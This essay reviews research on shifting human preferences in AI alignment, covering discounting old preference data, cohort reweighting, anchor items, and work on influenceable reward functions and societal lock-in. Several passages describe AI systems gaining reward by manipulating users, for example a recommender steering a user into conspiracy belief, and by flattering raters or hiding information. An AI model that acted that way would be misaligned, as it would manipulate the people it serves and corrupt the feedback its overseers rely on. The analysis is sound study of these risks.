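No method can promise good results if preferences may change without limit. Son and colleagues prove their guarantee for a simplified model whose behaviour depends on a list of d numbers, θ. If θ_t is the best setting for people's preferences at step t, the total distance it travels must stay within a limit, B_T:

Σ ‖θ_(t+1) − θ_t‖ ≤ B_T

The movement can be sudden or gradual, but a preference that swings away and back uses up the limit twice. For a given limit, the proof sets the discount at

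γ = 1 − (B_T / (dT))^(1/2)

More drift calls for a lower γ, which means faster forgetting. In a small simulation by Son and colleagues, θ had eight numbers and moved a distance of about 3.14 over 100 steps. For these values, the formula gives a γ of about 0.94.

The proof splits the error in θ into two parts. *Learning error* comes from having a limited number of comparisons, and *tracking error* comes from old comparisons that reflect old preferences. Together they determine the model's regret, which is how far its average score at time T falls short of the best achievable. With n comparisons and the recommended γ, the regret is at most of the order of

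d · B_T^(1/2) · n^(−1/4)

When preferences drift, the bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the amount of data, leaving out logarithmic factors. Standard methods achieve n^(−1/2) when preferences do not drift. To halve the bound, a developer needs 16 times as much data with drift, compared with four times as much without it.

Even this assumes that B_T stays fixed as the data grow. If preferences drift at a steady pace, B_T grows in proportion to the number of steps, and therefore to n, since the proof assumes a roughly constant number of comparisons per step. The bound then rises with n^(1/4) instead of falling. More history stops helping because, under steady drift, the formula for γ gives the same value however long the record is, and a γ of 0.95 never yields more than 39 steps' worth of information. A developer who wants to estimate current preferences more accurately has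 to collect more comparisons per step.

The proof also assumes that the developer knows B_T, which nobody does for real preferences. A developer can instead hold back the latest comparisons, train with several values of γ, and keep the value whose model best predicts the held-back choices.

### Tests on simulated drift

Son and colleagues tested NS-DPO on Llama-2-7B, a chat model that Meta released in 2023. They simulated changing preferences by assigning existing prompts and answers to 100 artificial time steps and changing the rule that decided which answer won. They then measured how often the trained model gave the higher score to the answer that won under the rule for step 101. The experiments did not include raters who changed their minds or were replaced by younger ones.

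| Simulated change | Where the preferences came from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual change of opinion | Survey answers from the US, blended step by step into those of Germany, Japan or Brazil | NS-DPO above 60%, DPO about 55% |
| Sudden change of judge | One reward model, then another | NS-DPO ahead by up to 20 points |
| Gradual change of priority | A score for helpfulness, blended into a score for safety | NS-DPO ahead by more than 10 points |
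| No change | One reward model throughout | No difference |

The largest gaps appeared when the change was recent and affected most pairs. If the judge changes at step 81, only 20% of the comparisons reflect the new preferences, so DPO mostly learns the old ones. Discounting with γ = 0.95 gives that 20% about 65% of the weight. But at this γ the new preferences outweigh the old ones only after 14 steps, and a model trained before then will still mostly follow the old judge.

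Several experimental choices made the drift easier to correct. For the survey data, the researchers kept only answers on which the two countries differed by at least 20 percentage points. In the helpfulness and safety experiments, they set γ with a formula that used the date of the change, which a developer would not know. In the experiment that switched reward models, NS-DPO did no better than DPO until the preferred answer had changed in more than 70% of the pairs, although in the helpfulness and safety data it had an advantage at 70% if the change was recent. No evidence on human attitudes suggests that a new generation reverses most of its elders' choices between pairs of answers. The experiments show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but they don't estimate how much it would help on real preference data.

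Son and colleagues also tried the simpler method of adding the time step to each prompt and letting the model learn the trend. This did no better than ordinary DPO on the survey data. One likely reason is that step 101 never appeared in training, so the model had to extrapolate from the number alone. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) instead gives the model a few new comparisons, from which it infers the current scores without retraining. The paper proves that this can work for preferences that were not in the training data if the examples also record how long each person took to choose. The developer still has to collect new comparisons from the right people.

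### When only part of the picture changes

Discounting weakens all old evidence at the same rate, although much of it may still be accurate. Someone who used to want short answers and now wants detailed ones still cares whether the facts are right. In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) propose a method that forgets selectively. PEARL is a small network that predicts how a particular person will rate each of several answers and picks one to show. It does not change the language models that write the answers.

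PEARL keeps a running average of its prediction errors for each person:

new average = 0.3 × old average + 0.7 × latest error

When an error exceeds the person's average, PEARL becomes less certain about answers with similar features and experiments more with that person. Its confidence about unrelated features does not change. The inventors calculate that if preferences shift along 5 of 128 features, uniform discounting must add about 25 times as much total uncertainty as PEARL to raise uncertainty about those 5 by the same amount.

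They tested it on PRISM, where people had rated answers from 21 models. After training on half of each person's ratings, they reversed the rating scale for some people, so that their favourite answers became their least favourite. The table gives each method's average rating, from 0 to 1, when the scale was reversed for half the people.

| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Best available answer every time | 0.875 |
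| PEARL | 0.641 |
| Regular updating, no experimenting | 0.601 |
| Best sliding window | 0.560 |
| Random choice | 0.542 |
| No updating | 0.541 |

A mild discount did about 2.5 points worse than PEARL, and a stronger one did about 6 points worse. When 75% of the people had flipped their preferences, a model that never updated scored 0.480, which is below random choice. When preferences were stable, PEARL scored 0.681, slightly below the 0.684 for regular updating.

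This test shows that PEARL can adapt to people who have changed without forgetting those who haven't. It falls short as a test of partial drift because the flip reversed everything a person liked at once, so it is less clear whether PEARL can separate one changed taste from a person's other tastes. The error tracker also reacts to a single surprise, and people in the kidney study departed from their usual answer up to 20% of the time without any lasting change of view.

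Under pure cohort replacement, nobody changes their mind, so a detector that tracks individuals would find no change. PEARL could still serve later cohorts well, because it would learn each newcomer's tastes from their own ratings. But this is personalisation, so a developer who trains one model for everyone could not use PEARL this way.

A drop in a rater's agreement with other people may also mean that the rater has become worse at the job. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, built a system that decides case by case whether to answer or to pass the case to a human expert. It passes the case on when

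chance that the expert is right at time t ≥ chance that the system's best answer is right

One paper cites a study of 197 radiologists whose rate of correctly clearing healthy scans fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. In tests on image labelling, chest X-rays and hate speech, the paper's system, which uses the expert's accuracy on recent cases, beat systems that assume constant skill. The experts in these tests were simulated, although some of their accuracy curves came from real image labellers.

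This approach needs fixed correct answers, which preference data lack. If a developer applied it to raters and used an earlier cohort's choices as the correct answers, the system would treat younger raters with different standards like tired experts and learn to ignore them.

### Discounting and cohort drift

NS-DPO weights each rating by its date, regardless of the rater's year of birth, so whether discounting follows cohort drift depends on whom the developer recruits. The table shows results for the earlier example, in which 70% of older and 40% of younger people prefer answer A, with γ = 0.95 over 100 steps. The population goes steadily from 80% older to 80% younger in the first two rows and stays 80% older in the third.

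| Who supplies the ratings | A's share, unweighted | A's share, discounted | A's true share now |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh cross-section of the population at every step | 55% | 49% | 46% |
| The same panel throughout, 80% of it older | 64% | 64% | 46% |
| A pool that is 80% older until step 80, then all younger | 59% | 49% | 64% |

Discounting helps in the first row, where it correctly puts B narrowly ahead. It has no effect in the second, since the panel's answers never change. It makes the estimate worse in the third, because the shift in answers came from a change of recruitment platform rather than a change in society. A developer with only dates and choices could not distinguish the first row from the third.

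Another problem is that generational change is slow. In Davis's models of American survey answers, generational turnover shifted opinion by a little under 0.8 points a year. At that pace, an unweighted dataset covering the last five years would be about 1.9 points behind the present. Discounting older data by 5% a month would reduce the lag to 1.0 point, but 60 months of data would then carry only as much information as 36. For generational change alone, that reduction isn't worth the lost information. Discounting makes more sense for changes that affect people of all ages within months, such as the rise and fall of "delve".

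No value of γ can make up for people who are missing from the data. If all the raters were 18 or over in 2026, none were born after 2008, and reweighting the data by date will not reveal what people born later prefer.

### Separate models for each cohort

If developers record when raters were born, they can fit a separate set of scores, r_c, for each birth cohort c and combine them according to population forecasts:

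share preferring A at time t = Σ w_c(t) · sigmoid(r_c(A) − r_c(B))

where w_c(t) is the cohort's expected share of the adult population. The formula averages predicted choices. Averaging the scores themselves can give a different winner. Suppose 15% of people belong to a cohort that prefers A 95% of the time, and the rest to one that prefers it 40% of the time. Averaged choices put A at 48%, but averaged scores put it at 52%, because the small cohort's strong preference counts for more.

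The forecasts of w_c(t) are the most reliable part, since everyone who will be an adult in 2040 had been born by 2022. The preferences are harder to forecast. Imagine that 70% of today's over-55s and 40% of younger adults prefer A, and that over-55s are 40% of adults, so A is ahead with 52%. In 30 years, today's over-55s might make up 5% of adults and today's younger adults 50%. The remaining 45% would be people who are now children or not yet born. If q is the share of them who prefer A, then

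A's share = 0.05 × 70% + 0.50 × 40% + 0.45 × q = 23.5% + 0.45q

which lies anywhere between 23.5% and 68.5%. A stays ahead only if q is above about 59%. If a developer assumes that the newcomers will be like today's younger adults, A's share comes out at 41.5%, but that assumption settles the very thing the developer wanted to find out.

This calculation also assumes that the difference is a cohort effect that lasts for life. If it is an age effect, the same data imply a correction in the opposite direction. If over-55s grew from 40% to 45% of adults as the population ages, A's share would rise to 53.5%. The survey panels provide some evidence for a cohort effect, at least for moral and political views.

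Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tested a closely related method that takes its targets from the present population. They set quotas for age and six other traits to match American adults, then selected raters with the kind of lottery used for citizens' assemblies. One version trained only on the selected raters' preferences. Another used all the raters' preferences and weighted each rater by their probability of being selected. The raters came from PRISM, and the models were small versions of Llama. GPT-5.2 judged how well the trained models followed 75 principles chosen by a representative group of about 1,000 Americans.

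The model trained on the panel drawn by lottery beat the ordinary model in 61.8% of comparisons, and the weighted version beat it in 52.0%. The smaller figure is probably the better guide to what representativeness adds, because Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted objective equals the average objective over all the panels the lottery could draw. The lottery panel's extra gain must therefore come from something else, possibly from the particular panel drawn. The quotas also left out a lot. The panel closely matched American adults on the quota traits, but only 56 of its 145 members were taking part from the US.

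Both versions reduce the effective amount of data. The panel used 145 of 1,394 raters and about a tenth of the comparisons. Weighting keeps every rater but makes the result depend heavily on groups with few raters. For example, 12% of the 672 American raters in Community Alignment were 55 or older, and weighting them up to 40% would reduce the effective sample to about 386.

Most datasets do not support these methods because they lack raters' demographics. Sana and colleagues call PRISM unusual in recording them. Chatbot Arena (or LMArena), a website where visitors vote on answers from two anonymous models, has far more votes, but *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) could divide a release of some 136,000 of them only by the language of the prompt. According to Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness data do not identify raters either.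 Developers cannot add birth years to these datasets afterwards, so they must decide to record them before the first round of collection.

### Collecting new comparisons

New data are the only source of information about new cohorts. They require fewer assumptions than a forecast, and the main one is that the new raters resemble the people the model serves. But new data are expensive to collect and describe only the present.

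*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues for asking the same users again later, because a person may like advice when they read it but regret following it. This can improve each judgment, but on its own it amounts to the second row of the table above.

Developers cannot rely on the usual accuracy test to know when they need new data, because it uses comparisons set aside from the original dataset, which are as old as the rest. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one dataset about helpfulness or harmlessness and tested them on others about the same quality, with different prompts, answers and labelling rules. Models that did well on this kind of held-out test often did much worse on the other datasets. A smaller model supplied the training labels, so the study did not test ordinary reward models.

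Le and colleagues reduced the problem by penalising a reward model when its internal representation of answers moved far from the one it had before training. This method gave the best result, or tied for it, in 41 of 60 comparisons. It still failed in some cases, including one where the larger model did 2.6 points worse on a new dataset than the small model used to train it. The shift here was between datasets and not over time, but the failures still show why a developer should check a 2026 reward model against choices people made in 2030 before relying on it that year.

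### Anchor items

*Anchor items* are prompts with fixed pairs of answers that a developer includes in every round of data collection. Since the prompts and answers stay the same, any change in which answers raters prefer must come from the raters or the conditions in which they work. Test designers repeat questions in a similar way to compare exams from different years.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examined Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of models that had not changed. Among 716,620 votes on English prompts, the share of voters who said both answers were bad rose by about 1.5 percentage points a month, from an average of 17%. It also rose in every other language with at least 20,000 votes, in some by more than twice as much. Changes to the website do not seem to explain the rise, as there was no clear jump around four of its larger updates.

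This is drift in real human judgments, which the NS-DPO and PEARL experiments had to simulate. The title attributes the drift to rising standards, which is plausible, but only the models were held fixed. Visitors wrote their own prompts and may have started asking harder questions, and the mix of visitors may also have changed. Cohort replacement is far too slow to explain the drift.

A Bradley-Terry model might not detect that raters have become stricter. If they become equally strict about both answers, r(a) and r(b) fall together and the gap between them stays the same. The time-dependent version has the same problem, because adding the same amount to all the scores for a prompt in a given year changes no prediction. On anchor items, raters should therefore judge whether each answer is good enough, as well as which is better.

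Anchors cost much less than a full round of collection because a few hundred pairs may be enough. They do not retrain the model, and they can miss changes on subjects they leave out. Developers also have to keep them secret, or later models will learn to write like the winning answers and raters will come to find that style ordinary. Old answers may seem dated even if they stay secret, so it helps to add new anchors in each round and use them alongside the old ones for a while before retiring any.

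Anchor items can also help a developer choose a method if it records raters' birth years. If people born in the 1980s have changed their choices since the last round, discounting old data is reasonable. If each cohort answers as before but the cohorts differ, reweighting is better. If the newest adults differ from everyone else, the developer needs more of their ratings. Detecting these patterns takes large samples. At the pace of turnover in the American surveys, an anchor item would shift by about 4 points in five years, and a developer would need roughly 2,700 raters in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift.

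## Which preferences should count when the model helps to change them

A developer can use anchor items to find out that the newest raters accept answers that older raters reject, but not to decide whether the model should follow the newer raters. That decision is harder if earlier models helped to form the newer raters' preferences. Following those preferences may reward the company's own influence, but disregarding them overrules the people who will use the model.

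*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formulates the problem mathematically. It starts with an example in which Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and order fast food. The assistant must either refuse, overriding what she wants now, or order the food and abandon the commitment she asked it to enforce.

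### A decision process in which the person changes

Engineers often describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the system takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function scores the move. The version that Carroll and colleagues propose, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), adds the person's *cognitive state*, θ, which covers anything that affects their judgment, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. It has five parts:

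⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of possible states of the world, Θ is the set of possible cognitive states, and A is the set of actions. T gives the probability of each new state of the world and of the person, given the current ones and the action. R_θ gives the score that a person in cognitive state θ would assign to a step. An action can therefore change the cognitive state of the person who judges it, so that person may score the same step differently before and after the action.

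Sometimes the person would judge the same policy (a rule for choosing actions) best in every cognitive state they could reach, and the system should follow it. When there is no such policy, the process is *normatively ambiguous*, and someone has to decide in which cognitive states the person's judgment counts before any policy can be called best.

The paper's main example is Bob, who could become a conspiracy theorist. At each step a recommender system can either show him conspiracy material, which puts him in the influenced state, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. In his natural state Bob scores the material at −100 and wants never to see it, even if he became a believer. In the influenced state he scores it at +100 and wants always to see it, even if he stopped believing, so no policy is best by both sets of preferences.

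Suppose the system maximises *real-time reward*, which is the score Bob gives at each step in whatever state he is in then. Showing him the material costs 100 the first time and earns 100 at every later step. If doing nothing scores zero, the total over H steps is

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

By influencing Bob, the system breaks even over two steps, gains 100 over three, and gains 800 over ten. Whenever its horizon (the number of steps it plans for) is longer than two, the best policy is to turn him into a conspiracy theorist, even though he objected at the start. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks are in effect maximising real-time reward, because each click records what the user wants at that moment.

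A stronger initial objection only lengthens the minimum horizon at which influence raises the total score. If the first showing lowered the score by 10,000 instead of 100, that horizon would be 102 steps. The paper proves a more general result for a person with two cognitive states and a change that cannot be undone. If the average score per step could be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, the system always has an incentive to cause the change when the horizon is long enough.

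Shorter planning horizons remove some of these incentives and create others. Clickbait wins attention immediately but leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations, so they rate later ones lower. A system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait every time, while one that plans further would take the lower later ratings into account. This problem was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

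Bob's case has the same numbers as that of a child who scores piano practice at −100 but will score it at +100 after learning to play, yet many people would want the child's teacher to persist. The numbers therefore can't be what makes Bob's case sinister. Carroll and colleagues make the same point by retelling Bob's case with other stories, and conclude that the mathematics of a case may not be enough to identify the right objective.

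### Eight ways to decide whose judgment counts

One way to protect Bob is to score every step by the preferences he had at the start, an objective called *initial reward*. If he started in his natural state, the system leaves him alone. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the developer recorded his preferences, the system keeps showing him conspiracy material, and if he loses interest by himself, it tries to draw him back. This is *reward lock-in*, in which the system keeps serving the preferences people had when its data were gathered and so holds back later change. Asking Bob again may not solve this, because while he is under the material's influence he will ask for more of it.

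Maximizing initial reward can even lead people to abandon the preferences it is meant to serve. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy. Under initial reward, only that ambition counts, so his assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he hates it once he is a poet and scores each step at −10.

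Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all, two of which they devised themselves (constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD).

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step, as they are then | Often makes influence pay, as with Bob |
| Final reward | The person as they end up | Ignores every earlier objection, so influencing Bob pays even over one step |
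| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Reward lock-in, and the unhappy poet |
| Natural-shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives no credit for helping people improve on that, and still produces the poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system must leave their development unchanged | Forbids good influence too, and often permits only inaction |
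| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Chooses clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences chosen as the correct one | Someone has to choose it, and the system may still push people away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person, each with a veto | Often permits only inaction |

ParetoUD is the most cautious. It allows a policy π only if every reachable version of the person would score it at least as highly as inaction:

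expected score of π under R_θ ≥ expected score of inaction under R_θ, for every θ

Among the policies that pass, the rule picks one that no other passing policy could improve on for one version of the person without being worse for another. A tutor could pass the test if the pupil would welcome the lessons both before and after having them. Bob's recommender could not pass, because in his natural state Bob prefers that it do nothing. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that the rule would probably recommend inaction in most real situations, which makes it of little use to anyone building a product.

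Preference training for chatbots has features of more than one row. Carroll and colleagues liken it to final reward because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. A model can then earn more reward by flattering raters, sounding authoritative or hiding information. Preference training also resembles myopic reward when each judgment covers a single answer.

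The paper demonstrates all eight failures with simple cases in which an objective goes wrong, and it does not estimate how often such cases occur. It also assumes that the system knows exactly how people's preferences will change. This strengthens its conclusion, since even perfect knowledge would not settle whose judgment should count. Its authors remain cautiously optimistic because people manage, without a theory, to help friends whose wishes change.

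### From one person to successive cohorts

Carroll and colleagues mention that the changing reward functions could represent a group's combined preferences, but they do not develop the idea, so applying their model to generations is an inference.

Let θ be the mix of judgments in a population at a given date. A developer who keeps training on data from 2025 is then close to the initial-reward objective, because the developer scores every answer by the judgments of 2025 raters, whoever reads it. If a developer had trained a chatbot on the views of Americans in 1972 and never updated it, that era's support for a ban on interracial marriage would still have the same weight today. A developer who constantly retrains on new choices is closer to the real-time objective, because people judge each answer by the standards they hold when they see it.

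The comparison with real-time reward is the less exact of the two. Bob's recommender gains by influencing him because its score includes his later approval. Ordinary preference training scores one answer or one conversation at a time, so a model's score doesn't depend on whether raters in 2035 will like its answers, and retraining alone gives it no incentive to shape their preferences. It may still shape them as a side effect. A developer would create an incentive by choosing between models based on how satisfied users were several years later.

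With cohorts, the people who object are different from the people who later approve. For example, 100 older users might score a style of answer at −1 a year for their remaining 20 years, while 100 younger users who grew up with it score it at +1 a year for 60 years. The total is −2,000 + 6,000 = +4,000, so a developer who added up everyone's real-time scores would adopt the style. Unlike Bob, none of the older users ever came to approve of the change. The approval came from people who had never held the earlier preference, so it is hard to say either that the system manipulated anyone or that anyone agreed to the change.

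The definition of influence also becomes harder to apply. Carroll and colleagues measure influence against how a person's preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing. For a cohort that grows up with AI, that baseline is a childhood without AI, which nobody can observe. Comparing school districts that adopted AI at different times would capture only part of the difference AI made. A childhood without AI would not be free of influence either, since parents, schools and advertisers also shape what children want.

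Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024) write in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* that an AI system could shift a society's preferences by changing enough people's minds or by affecting who makes up the population. They add that less varied preferences may be easier to satisfy, which could give a system an incentive to reduce that variety.

### How serving a majority can enlarge it

Even without any incentive, a model can reinforce the preferences it learned. Let p be the share of people who prefer answer A, m the share of the model's answers that are A, and k the rate at which people's preferences move each year towards what they are given. Then

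next year's share = p + k(m − p)

In a hypothetical example, 60% of people prefer A, and the model always gives A because preference training tends to turn a majority preference among raters into a near-certain answer. If the share who don't prefer A shrinks by 5% each year, the share who do rises to 62% after one year, 76% after ten (1 − 0.4 × 0.95¹⁰), and 86% after 20. A developer who retrained every year would find A further ahead each time and take this as confirmation. Fresh data do not break the feedback loop, because they measure preferences that the model has already changed.

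If the model instead gave A only as often as people preferred it, m would equal p and the share would stay at 60%. Klassen and colleagues discuss such models, which give each kind of answer as often as the population would. They also propose *temporal pluralism*, in which a system reflects different people's values at different times, as friends might take turns choosing a restaurant. But a model that gives B 40% of the time will disappoint more people today than one that always gives A.

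Feedback can also work against cohort replacement. Suppose that 2% of the population is replaced each year by newcomers, of whom only 30% prefer A. Without feedback, A would lose its majority after about 20 years and its share would keep falling towards 30%. With the 5% feedback, its share would rise towards 80%. Because cohort replacement is slow, any feedback above 0.8% a year would keep A ahead permanently. This would be reward lock-in across a whole society, and it could happen without anyone being deceived.

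Nobody has measured the rate k for preferences about AI answers, and it may be close to zero. In one of the conversation experiments, the shift in people's values faded within minutes. The rate can also be negative if people grow tired of what they are always given, which is one possible reason speakers dropped "delve".

### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) studied a similar loop for beliefs. They hypothesise that models learn people's views and repeat them back, people mistake the repetition for independent support, and the population eventually settles on false beliefs that new evidence can hardly change.

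In their mathematical model, each person makes noisy measurements of some unknown quantity and combines them with an AI system's estimate. The AI builds its estimate from what people tell it. People do not realise that their own opinions are coming back to them, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence, and the cycle repeats. Lock-in occurs when

(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂ > 1

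N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's stated confidence, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's. The product (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is the factor by which confidence grows each time it passes from people to the AI and back. If the product is below 1, the repeated confidence fades and everyone's estimate converges on the truth. Above 1, it grows faster than new evidence comes in, and people become certain of early errors. With 100 people, the product exceeds 1 whenever both weights exceed 0.1.

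Qiu and colleagues point out that trust tends to shrink as groups grow, so society may not have passed this threshold even though hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. If the AI averaged people's views instead of adding up their confidence, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the product would equal λ₂. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI more than their own evidence. The model also assumes that questions have correct answers. This suits a question such as whether a drug works, but not a taste for blunt or polite replies, where a population can lose variety without being mistaken.

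The researchers then simulated 100 people, all played by the language model GPT-4.1 Nano. These agents held opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, for example on whether population decline will be good for young people. In each round they consulted an "authority", which they believed to be an expert but which only summarised the group's own opinions. On all four topics, opinions eventually clustered near one extreme. The result shows that the loop can work in ordinary language. It is weak evidence about people, because one model played every part, the instructions set how far the agents trusted the authority, and the agents received no new facts that could correct them. Qiu and colleagues want later simulations to include such facts.

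Their real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. The researchers arranged the concepts in users' messages into a tree, from general to specific, and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be. For concepts about morality, politics or religion, diversity fell over the year in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, as the hypothesis predicts if each version has learned from more recent users. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures of diversity pointed to a decline after version changes, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

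Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why diversity dropped at those dates and call the evidence preliminary. A new version differs from the old one in more than its exposure to recent users. It may refuse some subjects or handle others better, which would change what people use it for. Messages also show what people talk about rather than what they conclude, so users who ask about the same election could hold very different views of it. Qiu and colleagues propose random assignment as a better test, for example with a browser extension that alters what a chatbot says to some users.

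Some experiments suggest that people can slow or prevent convergence. According to *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), Shiiku and colleagues found that groups of only AI models lost diversity as they revised one another's stories, while mixed groups of people and models balanced creativity and diversity better. Gaubert and colleagues reported preliminary evidence that opinions end up less polarised in mixed networks. This finding is harder to interpret because less polarised opinions may also be more alike.

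### When a change of preference is legitimate

Developers who treated every change that AI helped to cause as suspect would have to ignore people who had learned something from it. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, preferences can change because people learn facts, reflect, adapt to what is available to them, drift in their values, or decide to change, as when someone practises an art to appreciate it better. Learning a fact leaves a person better informed, but drifting in one's values or coming to accept an oppressive situation does not, and in those cases there is no obvious reason to replace the earlier preferences with the later ones.

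Deliberate influence is not always wrong. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools try to teach fairness and self-control, and that public health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking. On this view, the task is to decide which kinds of AI influence on preferences to allow, because preventing all such influence is neither possible nor desirable.

Whether a preference should count depends largely on how the person came to hold it, which preference data do not record. Suppose two people now accept a chatbot's claims without a source. One checked 200 of its answers over a year and found two mistakes. The other used a chatbot that sounded certain and never mentioned its errors. If both choose the unsourced answer in a comparison, their choices have the same effect on a reward model's training.

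### Five positions and one case

The main positions on whose preferences should count give different advice about the following case. It is 2045, and most adults born after 2015 accept an AI's statement as sufficient evidence for a claim. Given a long answer with sources and a shorter one without, they pick the shorter one, while older raters pick the one with sources. A developer has to decide whether the next model should leave sources out. (Nobody has shown that such a cohort is on its way.)

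On one view, the developer should **follow current preferences** and leave the sources out, or offer them on request. The argument is that the younger adults are the model's main users and know what they find useful, and that older generations' disapproval is weak evidence because they often disapprove of how younger ones do things.

Critics reply that the developer helped create the preference. If earlier models led people to stop asking for sources, a developer who treats that choice as an independent judgment makes the same mistake as the people in Qiu and colleagues' model, who hear their own opinions repeated and take them as new evidence. Defenders can answer that every preference has causes, and that nobody dismisses a reader's taste because books formed it. This is a fair answer when only taste is involved, but it is less convincing when people are deciding what to believe, because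 a sincere belief can still be false.

The model should follow people's **informed preferences**, meaning what they would want if they knew more and had thought about it. A developer could tell a sample of younger raters how often the model is wrong, show them some of its mistakes and ask them to choose again. If they still prefer the short answer, the developer can follow that preference with more confidence.

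Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard this as a partial solution because it cannot settle cases in which people's values have changed and no fact would change them back. It is also hard to apply to the example of sources, because someone has to decide what counts as good information before finding out what informed people would want, and the cohorts disagree about that. Younger raters might accept an error rate reported by the AI itself, while older ones would want an outside audit. The method works best when both groups accept the same test, such as whether a predicted event took place.

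Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers should align AI systems with negotiated norms instead of preferences. When raters compare answers, they mostly judge whether an answer meets a standard such as helpfulness or truthfulness, not whether they would enjoy it. Their choices are therefore evidence about a standard, and the standard itself should come from agreement among the people the system affects. It can differ with the system's role. For example, people might agree that a medical assistant must always give sources and that a cooking assistant need not, whatever most users would choose in a comparison.

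Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer several replies to the worry that people may fail to agree. Developers can ask what people would agree to without holding a negotiation each time. Where a system hardly affects anyone else, each group can have its own system. Disagreement is dangerous mainly where one group's system harms others, and people have reason to accept at least minimum safety standards in those cases. They also expect people to agree on norms more easily than on a ranking of every possible outcome.

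These replies work less well between generations than between groups alive at the same time. The younger adults in this case are at most about ten years old in 2026, and some are not yet born, so they cannot bargain over the norms they will inherit. If every cohort renegotiates, one that accepts an AI's word may vote to drop the requirement for sources. The approach would still slow the change and make people argue about it openly, whereas a reward model would absorb the change without anyone deciding on it.

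**Govern how preferences form.** Kanwal and Tran would allow a system to pursue people's wellbeing only within limits on how it changes them. They propose five:

- *Inner coherence*: the system should not set people's short-term wants against their longer-term goals and values.
- *Reflective endorsement*: people should not regret the outcome when they look back on it.
- *Bounded influence*: there should be caps on how far people's preferences move from where they would have been under some comparison policy, both at any one time and in total.
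- *Epistemic integrity*: the system should not increase factual error in the beliefs on which preferences depend.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty*: when it is unclear what people want, the system should keep their options open.

In the feedback example, the comparison could be a model that gives each answer as often as people prefer it. With a cap of ten percentage points, the model that always gave A would then have been stopped in its sixth year.

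The limits lead to different conclusions in the case of the sources. Reflective endorsement doesn't help, because people who accept an AI's word will look back and approve, just as Bob would, which is the same weakness that final reward has. If the cohort thinks the model is right 99% of the time and the true figure is 90%, epistemic integrity clearly rules out making that error worse. But if people's trust matches the model's real accuracy, the model doesn't violate epistemic integrity, even if people can no longer check anything. Empowerment would then be the main reason to keep the sources, because people who might later want to check an answer need something to check it against.

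Kanwal and Tran do not specify the sizes of the caps, the comparison policy or how to measure error, and they accept that other sets of limits are possible. A critic could say that this moves the hard choices into the settings. Kanwal and Tran reply that developers already make these choices without stating them, and that people can at least dispute a number in a formula. They also concede that comparing with non-intervention is a poor guide where people's existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction.

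**Model moral progress.** The last position, which the ProgressGym project proposes, is that a system could learn from history how moral views change and carry that change forward. This is appealing because past majorities were often wrong. A model that could recognise which changes were improvements could stop giving weight to support for a ban on interracial marriage while the ban's supporters were still alive.

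History shows which way attitudes moved but not whether they improved, so the system needs a standard of progress that the record alone cannot supply. In the case of the sources, the past few centuries support two opposite forecasts. They can be described as a long retreat from accepting claims on authority, which would mean the cohort of 2045 is going backwards. They can also be described as a growing and mostly successful reliance on experts and instruments that few people can check for themselves, which would mean the cohort is continuing the trend.

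### Learning or lost competence

Whether the younger cohort is right to accept an AI's word depends partly on facts that researchers could measure. Checking a claim is worth the trouble when

e × L > c

Here e is the chance that the answer is wrong, L is the time a person would lose by acting on a wrong answer, and c is the time it takes to check. For simplicity, we assume that a check catches every error.

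Suppose a mistake in a travel plan wastes 30 minutes and checking takes two. With a chatbot that is wrong 20% of the time, a check saves six minutes on average, so careful people check. With one that is wrong 2% of the time, a check saves only 0.6 minutes, so they stop. Younger raters who stop checking have adapted correctly to a better tool, much as people stopped redoing a calculator's sums by hand, though older raters might call them credulous. For a drug dose, where a mistake could do as much harm as losing 1,000 minutes or far more, a check is still worth at least 20 minutes even at an error rate of 2%. People who have learned when to trust the model will therefore stop checking travel plans but keep checking doses.

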